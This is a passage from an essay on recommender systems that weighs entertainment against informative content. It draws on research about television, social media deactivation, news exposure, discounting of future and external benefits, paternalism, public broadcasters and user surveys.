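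Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places that were similar except that hills blocked the Mediaset signal in some of them. In a 2012 survey that tested adults, people who had been under 10 in 1985 scored about 17 points lower in numeracy and 13 points lower in literacy for each standard deviation of additional signal strength. The average Italian scored about 250 on these tests, and the gaps amount to a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation. People who were 10 or older when the channels arrived showed no measurable loss.

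This survey covered only 4,598 people of all ages, so the estimates are very uncertain. Given the standard errors, the true loss in numeracy could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points, and there might be no loss in literacy. Military records on 1.36 million young men give more precise estimates and show smaller effects. Average scores on the army's intelligence test fell by 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The share of conscripts who scored too low to serve rose by between 8% and 25%, from a base of 2.4%. Early exposure to Mediaset therefore seems to have had little effect on the average child but a larger effect on children who were already struggling.

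Places with a stronger early signal also gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and the difference persisted through five elections, until 2008. Among people who were under 10 in 1985, the difference was 7.8 points. This group was also less interested in politics and less likely to belong to voluntary associations. Durante and colleagues think that weaker skills and less civic interest made people more receptive to simple populist messages. They found that Berlusconi's party did better among less educated voters and used simpler language than its rivals, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

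It is harder to say whether entertainment itself caused the harm. Mediaset broadcast for about 16 hours a day, compared with RAI's 11 hours in 1983, so children may have watched more television of any kind and read or played less. But Durante and colleagues cite work by Gentzkow and Shapiro, who found that the arrival of television in 1950s America slightly raised children's test scores. The effect of television probably depends as much on what children would otherwise be doing as on what they watch.

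### Adults who can always avoid the news

Most feed users are not small children, and the Italian results give little reason to think that entertainment makes adults less able. But it could still keep them from learning things they would otherwise have picked up by accident. When American viewers had only a few channels, the networks all showed the news around dinner time, and many people who had switched on the television to relax watched it because nothing else was on.

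In *News vs. Entertainment*, Prior (2005) argued that cable television and the internet ended this arrangement because people who liked news could now get more of it and everyone else could avoid it. To test this, Prior asked 2,358 Americans in 2002 to rank ten kinds of television programme and tested their political knowledge. A year later, 1,650 of them answered a second survey. Among people with neither cable nor the internet, programme preferences made little difference to political knowledge. Among those with both, people who ranked news first scored about 27% higher than those who disliked it. The gap between the most and least educated was only 9%.

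Prior's estimates make it possible to work out who gains from wider choice. Let $r$ run from 0, for people whose favourite genre is news, to 5, for people who dislike it. Compared with a similar person who has neither cable nor the internet, someone with both scores higher by

$$1.09 - 0.45\,r$$

points in the second survey, on a test where predicted scores range from about 8 to 10.

| Attitude to news | Share of people | Effect of having cable and internet |
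|---|---|---|
| Ranks it first | 5% | +1.09 |
| Ranks it second | 11% | +0.64 |
| Ranks it third | 14% | +0.19 |
| Ranks it fourth | 17% | −0.26 |
| Neither ranks nor dislikes it | 50% | −0.71 |
| Dislikes it | 3% | −1.16 |

The differences between the rows are more reliable than the point at which the effect turns negative, because Prior could only roughly estimate the overall effect of access. Voting followed a similar pattern. Among people who ranked news in their top three, having both cable and the internet raised the predicted probability of voting from 0.65 to 0.82. Among those who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

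This is a weaker natural experiment than the ones based on television signals because cable subscriptions were not assigned at random. Early subscribers may have differed from others in ways the survey missed. Prior accounted for each person's earlier score, which ruled out the simplest version of this objection, that news fans with cable had always known more. When Prior repeated the analysis with older election surveys and a cruder measure of taste, cable still widened the knowledge gap but the internet did not. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen compared 18 democracies between 1995 and 2015 in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, and they describe the idea that wider choice widens the gap as often stated but disputed.

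If Prior is right, we should expect recommender systems to further widen the gap in political knowledge between news fans and everyone else. A cable viewer who wants to avoid the news has to change the channel, while a feed that ranks by engagement learns to leave it out. Average political knowledge in the United States stayed roughly constant as the number of channels grew, which Prior explains by gains among news fans that offset losses among everyone else. An operator who tracks only users' average knowledge could therefore miss a large loss among the people who learn least.

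### What people learn from feeds in a few weeks

Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) tested the effect of news on social media by adding it to people's feeds. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, they asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and to switch on notifications. They randomly assigned some participants to news accounts such as France Info and the rest to accounts about subjects like cooking, films and art. None had been following the news accounts before.

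The news group learned slightly more about current events, answering 0.12 more questions correctly than the comparison group, or about one more question for every eight people. They also became a little better at telling true news stories from false ones, because they believed more of the true stories while their belief in false ones did not change. Their trust in the news rose as well. Altay and colleagues consider these effects small, as one might expect from two accounts among the hundreds that people follow.

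The feed may have contributed little to these gains. Participants who followed the accounts and turned on notifications answered 0.21 more questions correctly, whereas those who followed them without notifications showed no significant gain. These participants chose whether to turn notifications on, so other differences between the two groups could explain the result. But quite possibly most of the learning came from alerts on the phone's screen, which reach people however the recommender ranks the post. Altay and colleagues also warn that following a news account on TikTok might have no effect, because most TikTok users watch a feed that gives little priority to the accounts they follow.

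Other experiments ask people to stop using a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group of Americans deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Afterwards, the group knew less about the news and reported higher well-being. They had spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone.

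Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found the same pattern during the French presidential election of 2022. They offered a random half of 2,246 Facebook users €80 to stay off the platform for several weeks. They measured knowledge by asking participants to tell six true headlines from six invented ones. The group asked to leave Facebook did worse on this test, while their well-being improved by about 0.05 standard deviations, a very small amount. Only a little over a third of that group reported never checking their feed, so the effects of quitting completely may be larger. A 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which Arceneaux and colleagues summarize, also left people happier and less informed.

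The largest experiment of this kind had less clear results. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom left the platform for the six weeks before the American election. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Further analysis suggests that people who left knew less general news but may also have believed less misinformation, which would partly cancel out in an overall score.

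Facebook probably does inform some of its users, then, even though it isn't an educational service. One reason is that people who leave don't necessarily look for news elsewhere. Arceneaux and colleagues note that many participants in the 2018 experiment consumed more entertainment instead. In France, they sent some of the people who had left Facebook a series of messages with advice, including on how to check information, and found little evidence that the messages made them better informed.

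A feed can make people better informed and slightly less happy at the same time, which leaves its operator with an awkward choice. This does not show that the news made them unhappy, because people who left Facebook also gave up everything else on it, including holiday photos and arguments with strangers. Altay and colleagues isolated the effect of news but did not measure mood.

All of these experiments test knowledge that soon goes out of date. One question in France and Germany was about the date of the next European election, which was useful to know in March 2024 but is of little use now. A lasting benefit would have to come from something else, such as a habit of following reliable news or a better understanding of politics that helps people make sense of later events. Altay and colleagues suggest that both could develop over time. About half of the news group said they were unlikely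 to unfollow the accounts after the experiment. This is promising, but intentions are weak evidence of what people will be doing a year later.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Operators may not be able to rely on users' own judgments of how much they have learned. According to a summary of earlier research in *Navigating Social Media News Use* (Dreston and Neubaum, 2025), using social media consistently makes people feel more knowledgeable about politics without making them more knowledgeable.

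By contrast, Altay and colleagues found that their participants knew slightly more after two weeks but did not feel better informed. The two findings are compatible because general social media use is very different from following two established news organizations. Someone who scrolls past many headlines may recognize a topic the next day and mistake this for understanding, while someone who reads daily updates about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza may notice how much there is to know. In both cases, how informed people feel is a poor guide to what they have learned.

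These results bear only indirectly on short videos, where the feeling of having learned something may be especially misleading. A viewer can easily follow a clear 40-second clip on how vaccines work and still be unable to explain any of it an hour later. But Altay and colleagues suggest that short visual posts may help people remember the news by demanding less mental effort. Their experiment used Instagram news accounts that posted mostly videos and images, but it did not compare these with longer articles, so it can't show whether the format helped.

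An operator could check whether users learn anything lasting from informative clips with a fairly inexpensive experiment. It would show the clips to some randomly chosen users and something else to others, ask both groups how many questions on the subject they expect to get right, and then quiz them. A second quiz a month later, with new questions, would show how much they remembered. If clips raise expectations much more than scores, they make people feel informed without teaching them much. A ranking model that predicts whether users find an item "informative", as one of Facebook's does for news articles, would favour such clips.

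### Dramas that teach and news that misleads

The evidence so far has separated information from entertainment, but some of the programmes with the largest effects provided both. Children watched *Sesame Street*, for example, because it was fun. *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series on the music channel MTV, followed teenage mothers and showed how hard their lives were. In earlier work, Kearney and Levine estimated that it caused a sizable drop in births to teenagers. Kearney points out in the 2019 interview that MTV had not set out to do anything socially useful.

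Durante and colleagues also cite several studies, including one of soap operas by La Ferrara and co-authors, in which light entertainment and advertising had lasting effects on behaviour such as civic engagement and consumption. A drama can show how other people live and what happens to them, which a viewer may remember for longer than a list of facts. The influence can also be harmful or accidental. A recommender that classifies items by genre would label *16 and Pregnant* as entertainment and would not count any later effects on its viewers.

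*New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an analysis of millions of posts from seven platforms. When the same person shared articles from better and worse news sources, the articles from worse sources drew more engagement. An operator who gives all news a higher score and then ranks the articles by predicted engagement would therefore tend to promote the weaker ones. Altay and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing outlets that people generally trust and that have no strong party leaning, so their results are weak evidence about news in general.

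Slanted news can have large effects on the people who watch it. Among Italians who were 55 or older when Mediaset arrived, early access to its channels caused no measurable loss of civic interest, but it raised support for Berlusconi's party by 9.8 percentage points, more than among the youngest. Many of these older viewers had become attached to the channels and watched their news programmes once these began in 1991. Other research had found that this news was strongly biased towards Berlusconi, and Durante and colleagues think it explains the older viewers' votes.

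Outright falsehoods appear to be a smaller problem for most users. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* reviews research that found political misinformation to be a tiny part of what people see on social media. It also cites a 2016 panel study that found no clear relation between using Facebook and holding false political beliefs. Misinformation spreads much more widely in some fringe communities, so a low average can hide serious harm to a few people.

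Operators cannot rely on the label "news" or "educational" to identify content with lasting benefits. It would be better to judge an item by what people know or do differently after seeing it, although that takes much more work than sorting items by topic.

### How much of this applies to recommenders

The studies with the longest follow-up are about broadcast television, which shows the same programme to everyone who tunes in. The social media experiments are more relevant to operators but lasted only a few weeks.

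| Claim | Period covered | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Educational programmes help young children keep up at school | About 10 years | Broadcast television |
| Educational programmes raise adult wages | About 30 years, but too imprecise to confirm | Broadcast television |
| Early exposure to entertainment channels lowers adult skills | 27 years, with an uncertain size | Broadcast television |
| Wider choice separates people who follow news from people who avoid it | 1 year, without random assignment | Cable and internet |
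| Following news accounts raises knowledge of current events | 2 weeks | Instagram and WhatsApp, with notifications |
| Leaving Facebook lowers knowledge of current events | Up to 6 weeks, with mixed results | The whole platform |

None of these studies changed how a recommender ranks informative content and then followed its users for years. Some experiments cover the first steps. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how posts were selected and ranked affected what people believed.

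Altay and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Yu and co-authors played videos from news channels in the background on participants' YouTube accounts. YouTube's recommender responded by suggesting more news, and people watched more of it, which shows that a recommender can get people to consume more news without forcing them. But Altay and colleagues count the experiment among several that found little or no effect on outcomes such as knowledge and polarization, so the additional viewing may not have taught people much.

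The case for promoting informative content is strongest for young children. Researchers have found benefits in both trials and census data, the content they studied was made to teach, and the effects lasted long enough to matter at school. An operator who wants to promote news to adults has much less evidence, and would be relying mainly on small gains in knowledge over a few weeks and the hope that they accumulate.

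The more users give up, the better the evidence of lasting benefits has to be. Yu and co-authors found that people who received more news recommendations did not use YouTube any less. This doesn't prove that they enjoyed it as much, since engagement can mislead here as it can in other cases. But if people lose little enjoyment, even a modest chance of a lasting benefit could justify showing them somewhat more news. Replacing half of a tired nurse's dog videos with news would require much better evidence than anyone has produced.

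## Deciding whose benefit counts and over what period

With better evidence, an operator would know how large an item's benefits are, but would still have to decide how much a laugh tonight should count against a skill that becomes useful in ten years, or against a small improvement in the lives of the viewer's neighbours. Every operator makes this choice, including one who ranks by engagement and so gives no weight to benefits that don't affect clicks or viewing time.

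### Neglecting the future and ignoring other people

The following example gives three items invented scores for enjoyment, later benefit to the user, and external benefit (benefit to other people).

| Item | Enjoyment now | Own later benefit | Benefit to others | Total for the user | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Language lesson | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
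| Local election explainer | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The comedy ranks first if only enjoyment counts. The lesson ranks above it if the user's later benefit also counts, and the explainer ranks first only if benefits to other people count as well.

A user with present bias may pick the comedy even though the lesson would be better for them. If β is 0.5, the user values the comedy at 6, the lesson at 5.5 and the explainer at 2.5. If the user overcomes this bias completely, or the recommender corrects for it, the lesson rises to 8 and ranks first, but the explainer rises only to 3 and stays last. A user who cares only about their own life is not mistaken to rank it last, because most of its benefit goes to others.

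*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) applies this reasoning to voters. Learning about politics takes time, and the expected return is the voter's gain if the better party wins, multiplied by the chance that a single vote decides the election. Economists call it rational ignorance when a voter decides not to learn because the return is too small. Suppose the better candidate for mayor would be worth $200 to each of a town's 20,000 residents, and one vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive. An explanatory video that corrects a mistaken vote is then worth 2 cents to the viewer and about $400 to the other residents combined. If present bias halves the value the viewer puts on those 2 cents, removing the bias restores one cent.

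Downs adds that good policies benefit everyone in the majority, including people who did not help bring them about, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. One person studying the candidates also achieves little, since it takes many informed voters to put pressure on a government. A large recommender, however, can show an explainer to thousands of voters at once.

People may follow politics because they enjoy it, expect a very close vote, or want to influence other voters or the government. Everyone also picks up some political information without trying, and Downs gives the examples of small talk with friends and the radio on the drive to work. Feeds are now another such source, so how they rank content affects how much political information reaches people who would never look for it.

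Some external benefits of news are large enough to measure. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, found that when a local newspaper closed, municipal borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, or about $650,000 per bond issue. Taxpayers bear that cost even if they never read the paper. But the study is about losing a newspaper that reports on local government, so it doesn't show what one additional reader is worth.

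Clicks can also make people look less interested in serious news than they are. Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026), in *What do news readers want?*, analysed 605 million article visits to the website of a newspaper in a large American city. The site blocked non-subscribers after a few free articles without telling them how many they had left. Among people with similar reading habits, chance therefore largely determined which article someone was opening when the request to subscribe appeared. The researchers compared how often people then subscribed, and estimated that readers would pay about twice as much for an average local news article as for one from the entertainment staff. The newspaper would move staff from entertainment to local news and business to maximize subscription revenue, but in the opposite direction to maximize traffic.

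Even so, the sections that brought in the most subscription revenue lost money after salaries. Martin and colleagues estimate that the newspaper would need a subsidy of about $11,000 a year for each additional investigative piece.

Subscribers are an unusual minority, and most people turn down local news even when it is free. Hopkins and Gorton (2024), in *Unsubscribed and undemanding*, offered free online subscriptions to 2,529 people in Pennsylvania. Only 44 accepted, according to CJR's *They gave local news away for free. Virtually nobody wanted it* (2024). In North Carolina, the political scientist Andrew Trexler gave registered voters two months of free access to a local paper before the 2022 midterm elections. Only 3.8% ever logged in, Trexler reports in the University at Buffalo's *Making Local News Free to Read Does Not Increase Readership* (2026). The paper also sent them dozens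 of newsletters, and they opened more than half, but their political knowledge, turnout and trust in the media did not measurably change. These results fit rational ignorance, since free news still takes time to read. They also fit Trexler's suggestion that many people consider local papers poor and irrelevant.

### How soon the benefits arrive

An operator may reasonably give distant benefits less weight than immediate ones. Someone who studies a language might never visit the country where it is spoken, and forecasts become less reliable further into the future. The operator can apply a discount rate $r$ by dividing a benefit that arrives after $t$ years by $(1+r)^t$.

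Suppose the lesson pays off after ten years on average, and the explainer's later benefits arrive after two, halfway through the mayor's four-year term. The totals for everyone are then:

| Yearly discount rate | Comedy | Language lesson | Election explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 3% | 6 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 5% | 6 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 6 | 4.9 | 7.8 |

At a discount rate just above 5%, the lesson falls behind the comedy, while the explainer stays first throughout. Discounting here does the most harm to an item whose benefits all go to the user, contrary to the suggestion by Stray and colleagues that societal values are often the slower ones. Societal benefits can arrive sooner than personal ones, since an election may be three weeks away while a career lasts forty years.

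The order would be different for an explainer about a pension reform that takes effect in twenty years. With the same scores and a rate of 5%, its total would be 4.6, the lowest of the three. An operator therefore needs separate estimates of who receives a benefit and when it arrives.

The weight given to other people's benefit also has a large effect on the ranking. Without discounting, the election explainer ranks above the comedy only if a unit of benefit to others counts for more than half as much as a unit for the user, and above the lesson only if it counts for more than five-sixths as much. An operator who sets this weight at 0.3 may sincerely care about informing the public and still rank the explainer last.

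### Tastes that change with exposure

The claim that societal effects are slower is more convincing for culture. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) argues that recommenders influence what individuals consume in the short term and can shape the tastes of a whole population in the medium and long term. If so, earlier recommendations helped to produce the 6 for the comedy, so it is not a fixed fact about the user.

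In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the marketing researcher Samsun Knight describes a model of how short tests could lead a platform to reject music its listeners would come to enjoy more. People enjoy a style more as they get to know it, until they have heard too much of it. These changes take years, whereas platforms test recommendations over weeks or months. Suppose a familiar style gives a listener 5 units of enjoyment every month, and an unfamiliar one gives 1 in the first month, 2 in the second and so on, until it levels off at 8. After three months the new style has given 6 units in total and the familiar one 15, so a test of that length would reject the new style, even though its total would have overtaken the familiar one's in the tenth month. Knight suggests that a service that ranked music by engagement might have dropped hip-hop in the 1970s, since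 the genre took two decades to become the best-selling music in America.

In the model, a platform can also misread high engagement, which may mean that a song is good or only that the listener currently knows the style just well enough to enjoy it. A platform that doesn't distinguish the two keeps playing the song until the listener is sick of it. Its forecasts stay accurate because it correctly predicts the boredom that its own recommendations cause. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in Knight's 1,000 simulated trials of the model, moderate errors in the recommendations raised long-term enjoyment because they gave listeners a break from their favourites and exposed them to unfamiliar styles. No real listeners took part, and testing the idea on them would take years.

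A Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users gives some reason for optimism about accurate recommenders. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that better recommendations raised overall engagement and shifted viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The experiment does not test Knight's prediction, however, because viewing can spread across more titles without any individual viewer acquiring a new taste.

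Recommendations may also affect how well people know what they like. *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, by Rafieian and Zuo, uses a mathematical model of users and real film ratings to compare users who always follow a recommender with users who explore on their own. The recommender chose better films than even users who knew their own preferences perfectly, because people cannot observe some features of a film before watching it. But users who followed it learned less about their own tastes and would have chosen worse without it. Making the recommender unavailable at random a small part of the time restored nearly all of the learning and reduced enjoyment only slightly.

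A large trial in France suggests that exposure to news can also create a taste for it. Briole, Cage and Prat (2026), in *Making Teenagers Read Newspapers*, randomly assigned 243 high schools to receive a year's digital subscription to the national newspaper *Le Monde*, media literacy lessons, both or neither. Dudley (2026), in *Project gets high schoolers reading newspapers*, reports that about 70% of the students offered the newspaper activated their subscriptions, and 20% of those who had read it returned to its website months after the experiment. Briole and colleagues found that paid subscriptions were 8 percentage points higher nearly a year later. In deprived schools, knowledge of the news rose by 0.20 to 0.31 standard deviations.

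It's not clear why French teenagers took up an offer that American adults ignored. It may be because the teenagers were younger, received it through school, or had a whole year, or because *Le Monde* is a prestigious national paper. Whatever the reason, turning down an offer once is weak evidence about what someone could come to enjoy.

A harder question for the operator is whether to serve the tastes people have now or the ones they would acquire. If people are glad of a change afterwards, that isn't enough to show the change was good, because the same test could justify almost any change. For example, someone shown celebrity gossip for a year might also be glad to have discovered it. Their approval is better evidence if they also approve of how they acquired the taste, and keep the taste when alternatives are equally easy to reach.

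### Choices, reflection, well-being and civic needs

One position is that a recommender should follow people's choices. If a user keeps choosing comedies, it ranks comedies first. The operator does not need a theory of what is good for anyone and has little opportunity to impose its own opinions, and users can correct the recommendations by choosing something else. However, choices reflect present bias and past recommendations as well as what people want.

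A recommender system could also follow reflective preferences, meaning what people say on reflection they would like to consume. A language learner who keeps drifting into comedies would then get more lessons because they asked for them. Some people would also ask for election explainers because they care about their town. But reflection does not remove rational ignorance, since a person can think carefully and still decide that a 2-cent benefit is not worth ten minutes of their time.

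An operator could instead serve well-being as researchers measure it, through mood or satisfaction with life. Stray and colleagues describe a case where this seems attractive: a recommender can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos harm people with that condition. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to withhold the videos against the user's stated wishes. But measured well-being can also leave out things that matter, such as knowledge of the news, which declined in some experiments when people left Facebook.

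The remaining position is that recommenders should serve civic needs, which favours the election explainer. Helberger (2019) explains in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* that what citizens need depends on one's theory of democracy. In liberal theories, good citizenship mostly means voting. People may watch cat videos and celebrity news all year as long as they know enough when an election comes, and the media should alert them to serious problems like a burglar alarm. A recommender based on these theories could therefore follow users' interests most of the time and show more informative content before an election. It could even leave essential news to a part of the website that is the same for everyone. It would not have to give every opinion equal prominence, so popular views could rank higher.

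Under participatory and deliberative theories, citizens should also take part in public debate between elections. A recommender based on these theories has to maintain some shared space where people encounter opinions other than their own. Helberger notes that this can conflict with informing people. If every user gets exactly the news that suits them, each may be better informed, but the public has less to discuss together. An operator who promises to "serve democracy" has therefore not specified whether the explainer should appear for three weeks every four years or all the time.

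### Paternalism

The main objection to favouring informative content is that adults are entitled to decide how to spend their free time, and that an operator who overrides their choices for their own good treats them like children. Helberger traces the complaint that the media patronize their audience to liberal critics of traditional journalism, and notes that newsrooms' authority to judge what citizens need to know is contested. The staff who decide what is worthwhile may also just prefer what people like themselves read.

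No ranking is neutral, as people often reply, because something has to come first and whatever comes first gets more attention. But users can change a ranking that follows their choices by behaving differently, whereas a bonus for documentaries stays in place however often they skip them.

The argument from self-control is a stronger reply. If a user has asked for fewer comedies after eleven at night, a recommender that complies is carrying out the user's own plan. The objection then applies only when the operator guesses what the user's plan is or makes the plan hard to cancel.

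External benefits need a different justification, and the word "paternalism" is misleading here because the aim is to benefit other people, not the user. If the explainer replaces the lesson, the user loses 5 units and other people gain 6. This resembles a small tax on attention, so it raises the usual questions about taxes, such as whether the burden is fair, whether people know about it, and who approved it. Replacing the comedy instead would be better, because the user would lose only 3 units and other people would gain the same 6. The burden is also hard to impose, because a user who dislikes the explainer can close the app, and then neither the user nor the town gains anything.

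A more serious worry is that operators could use recommendations to influence elections. Downs points out that persuaders can sway uncertain voters without saying anything false, by supplying only the facts that help their side. An operator who chooses which election explainers to promote could do the same on a much larger scale. Berlusconi's channels appear to have won him votes even before they carried any news, so selecting political content can do harm even when the motive is good.

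It therefore matters who defines "informative". Users can judge what interests them, but they are unreliable judges of how much they have learned. Journalists and teachers know their subjects, though they may share the blind spots of their profession. Stray and colleagues drew on a broader range of views for their list of values. They combined existing lists from AI policy documents, BBC research and other sources, then asked about 40 experts from companies, universities, civil society and the media to rate and discuss the values. They don't claim that the result is universal, and the experts had no mandate from the people whose feeds it would affect.

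An operator can reduce the dispute by defining "informative" narrowly. Supporters of rival candidates may well agree that voters should know the election date, how to vote and what each candidate has promised, even if they never agree on which explainer shows the best judgment. A short quiz can check whether people learn these things from an explainer.

### Public broadcasters

Public broadcasters have an unusual advantage in answering these questions because a public mandate sets their objective. The BBC's Royal Charter requires it to serve all audiences with programmes and services that "inform, educate and entertain". ZDF, a German national broadcaster, works under a treaty between the German states that covers education, information, advice and entertainment. Shaping what people watch is part of these broadcasters' job, and Sørensen (2019) quotes the media scholar Nissen, who regards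 influence over the audience's choices as "the very reason why public media were established".

Public media organizations still have to compete for attention, because they can only inform people who use their services. According to *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on recommenders in British and European public media, these organizations adopted recommenders partly because they had been losing their audience to private companies.

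BBC staff describe in *Recommenders with Values* how they turn the mandate into software. They have one advantage over a social network, which is that the BBC makes or commissions everything it recommends, so every item has already passed through its editors. Their difficulty is that they know of no established set of metrics for public service values, and they consider the click rate only a very rough approximation. They proceed roughly as follows:

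- Data scientists look for models likely to raise engagement without making other things worse, such as the share of the catalogue that gets recommended.
- Editors and product managers help to define what a good recommendation is, and the team picks the model that fits best.
- Editors review recommendations in an internal web tool, where they grade each item on a scale and add comments. The model has to reach a standard that they accept.
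- The team then adds rules that reorder or remove items, for example to prevent legal problems or tasteless combinations, and automated tests check that the rules keep working.

Engagement remains a central measurement in this process, and the mandate influences recommendations through the choice of model, the editors' judgment and the final rules. This is a sensible use of expertise, but an editor's approval of a recommendation doesn't show whether the viewer learned anything. Good individual recommendations can also add up to a poor selection over a year. informitv's *Discoverability of public service media* (2025) summarizes a report on British broadcasters which found that viewers could find programmes about the arts, religion and international issues on BBC iPlayer by searching. The report also found that the recommender made viewers much less likely to come across such programmes unless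 they already watched them. Outsiders have trouble checking this. In *Public service streaming platforms should promote public service content. Why don’t they?*, the former BBC editor Roger Bolton complains that broadcasters are not open about how their streaming services recommend programmes.

*A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* argues that part of the problem lies in personalization itself. Public broadcasters are supposed to offer the full range of genres, serve minorities as well as majorities, and give people some experiences in common. Measurements that average over users can miss whether people have those common experiences. If 10% of all recommendations are for arts programmes, everyone might see a few, or a tenth of the audience might see nothing else while the rest see none. The researchers therefore developed a measure called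 commonality, meant to capture whether a population shares an experience of diverse content. Comedy and music can score well on it, so entertainment may have external benefits that the zero in the three-item example leaves out.

*The personalisation dilemma in public service media* (2025) still lists metrics for public service values as a research gap. Better metrics would not answer every question. The BBC's Charter names informing, educating and entertaining side by side, but does not specify how to weigh a documentary against comedies or how many years the BBC may wait for the documentary's benefits to appear.

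## Finding out what users value on reflection

The BBC's editors can judge whether a recommendation is good, but not whether a particular viewer will be glad to have spent the evening on it. To judge that, an operator has to find out what the viewer prefers on reflection. It can ask users about single items or the whole service, look at deliberate actions such as following an account, offer settings, or let users write down what they want.

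### Questions about single items

Until 2012 YouTube's recommender aimed for clicks alone. That year the company added watch time to the objective. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run, according to public evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected. YouTube later began asking viewers about individual videos. In 2018 one of its surveys offered the answers "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

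Four of those five answers are favourable because people rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 on an ordinary five-point scale, according to participants in the 2024 workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so the answers don't separate decent items from excellent ones.

An item-level survey can reveal what a user cared about in an item, which engagement does not. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the dress or the awards, and a platform can ask which. The platform can also choose users and items at random for the survey, whereas a small fraction of users produce most of the likes and comments.

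Few users see a given survey, so the platform has to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube trains a neural network on the answers and uses the predictions in its ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

One platform reported that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. This is weak. The predictions account for only 4% of the variation in the answers, and if both follow a bell curve, the post with the higher prediction is the one the user would rate higher only 56% of the time. But a feed picks the best of many posts, not the better of two. If ρ is the correlation and a post's prediction lies $z$ standard deviations above the average, the user's answer should on average lie

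$$\rho \times z$$

standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 predictions typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations up, so the user should rate that post about 0.65 standard deviations higher than an average one. Even a poor prediction can therefore improve a feed noticeably.

A model that predicts users' survey answers does not improve all parts of the feed equally. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some kinds of content than for others (cats versus politics, for example). A model that has learned little about lectures will predict a nearly average answer for all of them, so an outstanding lecture will seldom reach the top of the feed. To fix this, the platform would need to collect more survey answers about lectures.

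Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make *people* angry, or between asking whether users like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. Several platforms tried different wordings until the answers matched the quality scores they already had. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question, which it used to demote posts, because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

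Some results with user surveys are encouraging. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey in its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although other survey models did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for such a correlation.

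### What people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a recommender follows reflective preferences. The researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. Participants also rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict the "actual" and "ideal" answers for ten of the articles from the read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

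The predictions were off by an average of about 25 points on a 100-point scale. Still, the article with the highest predicted score was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance.

The main experiment involved 6,488 new people. The researchers preregistered it, recording their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants rated the 42 posts and were then recommended one of the ten remaining articles. Depending on the group, this was the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

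The two models often picked the same article for a person, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they picked different ones. For these people, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a story about a paternity scandal, and the "actual" model did the opposite.

| Measure (ratings from 1 to 7 unless marked) | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
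|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the tempting article more but felt better off after reading the other one. The choice resembles the one between the action film and the documentary. The researchers got ten of their eleven predictions right. The exception was that they expected the "actual" group to be keener to read similar articles in future, but found no difference.

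The trade-off looks favourable partly because the researchers chose the ten articles for their large gaps between people's actual and ideal preferences. In an ordinary feed, the two rankings would probably be more alike.

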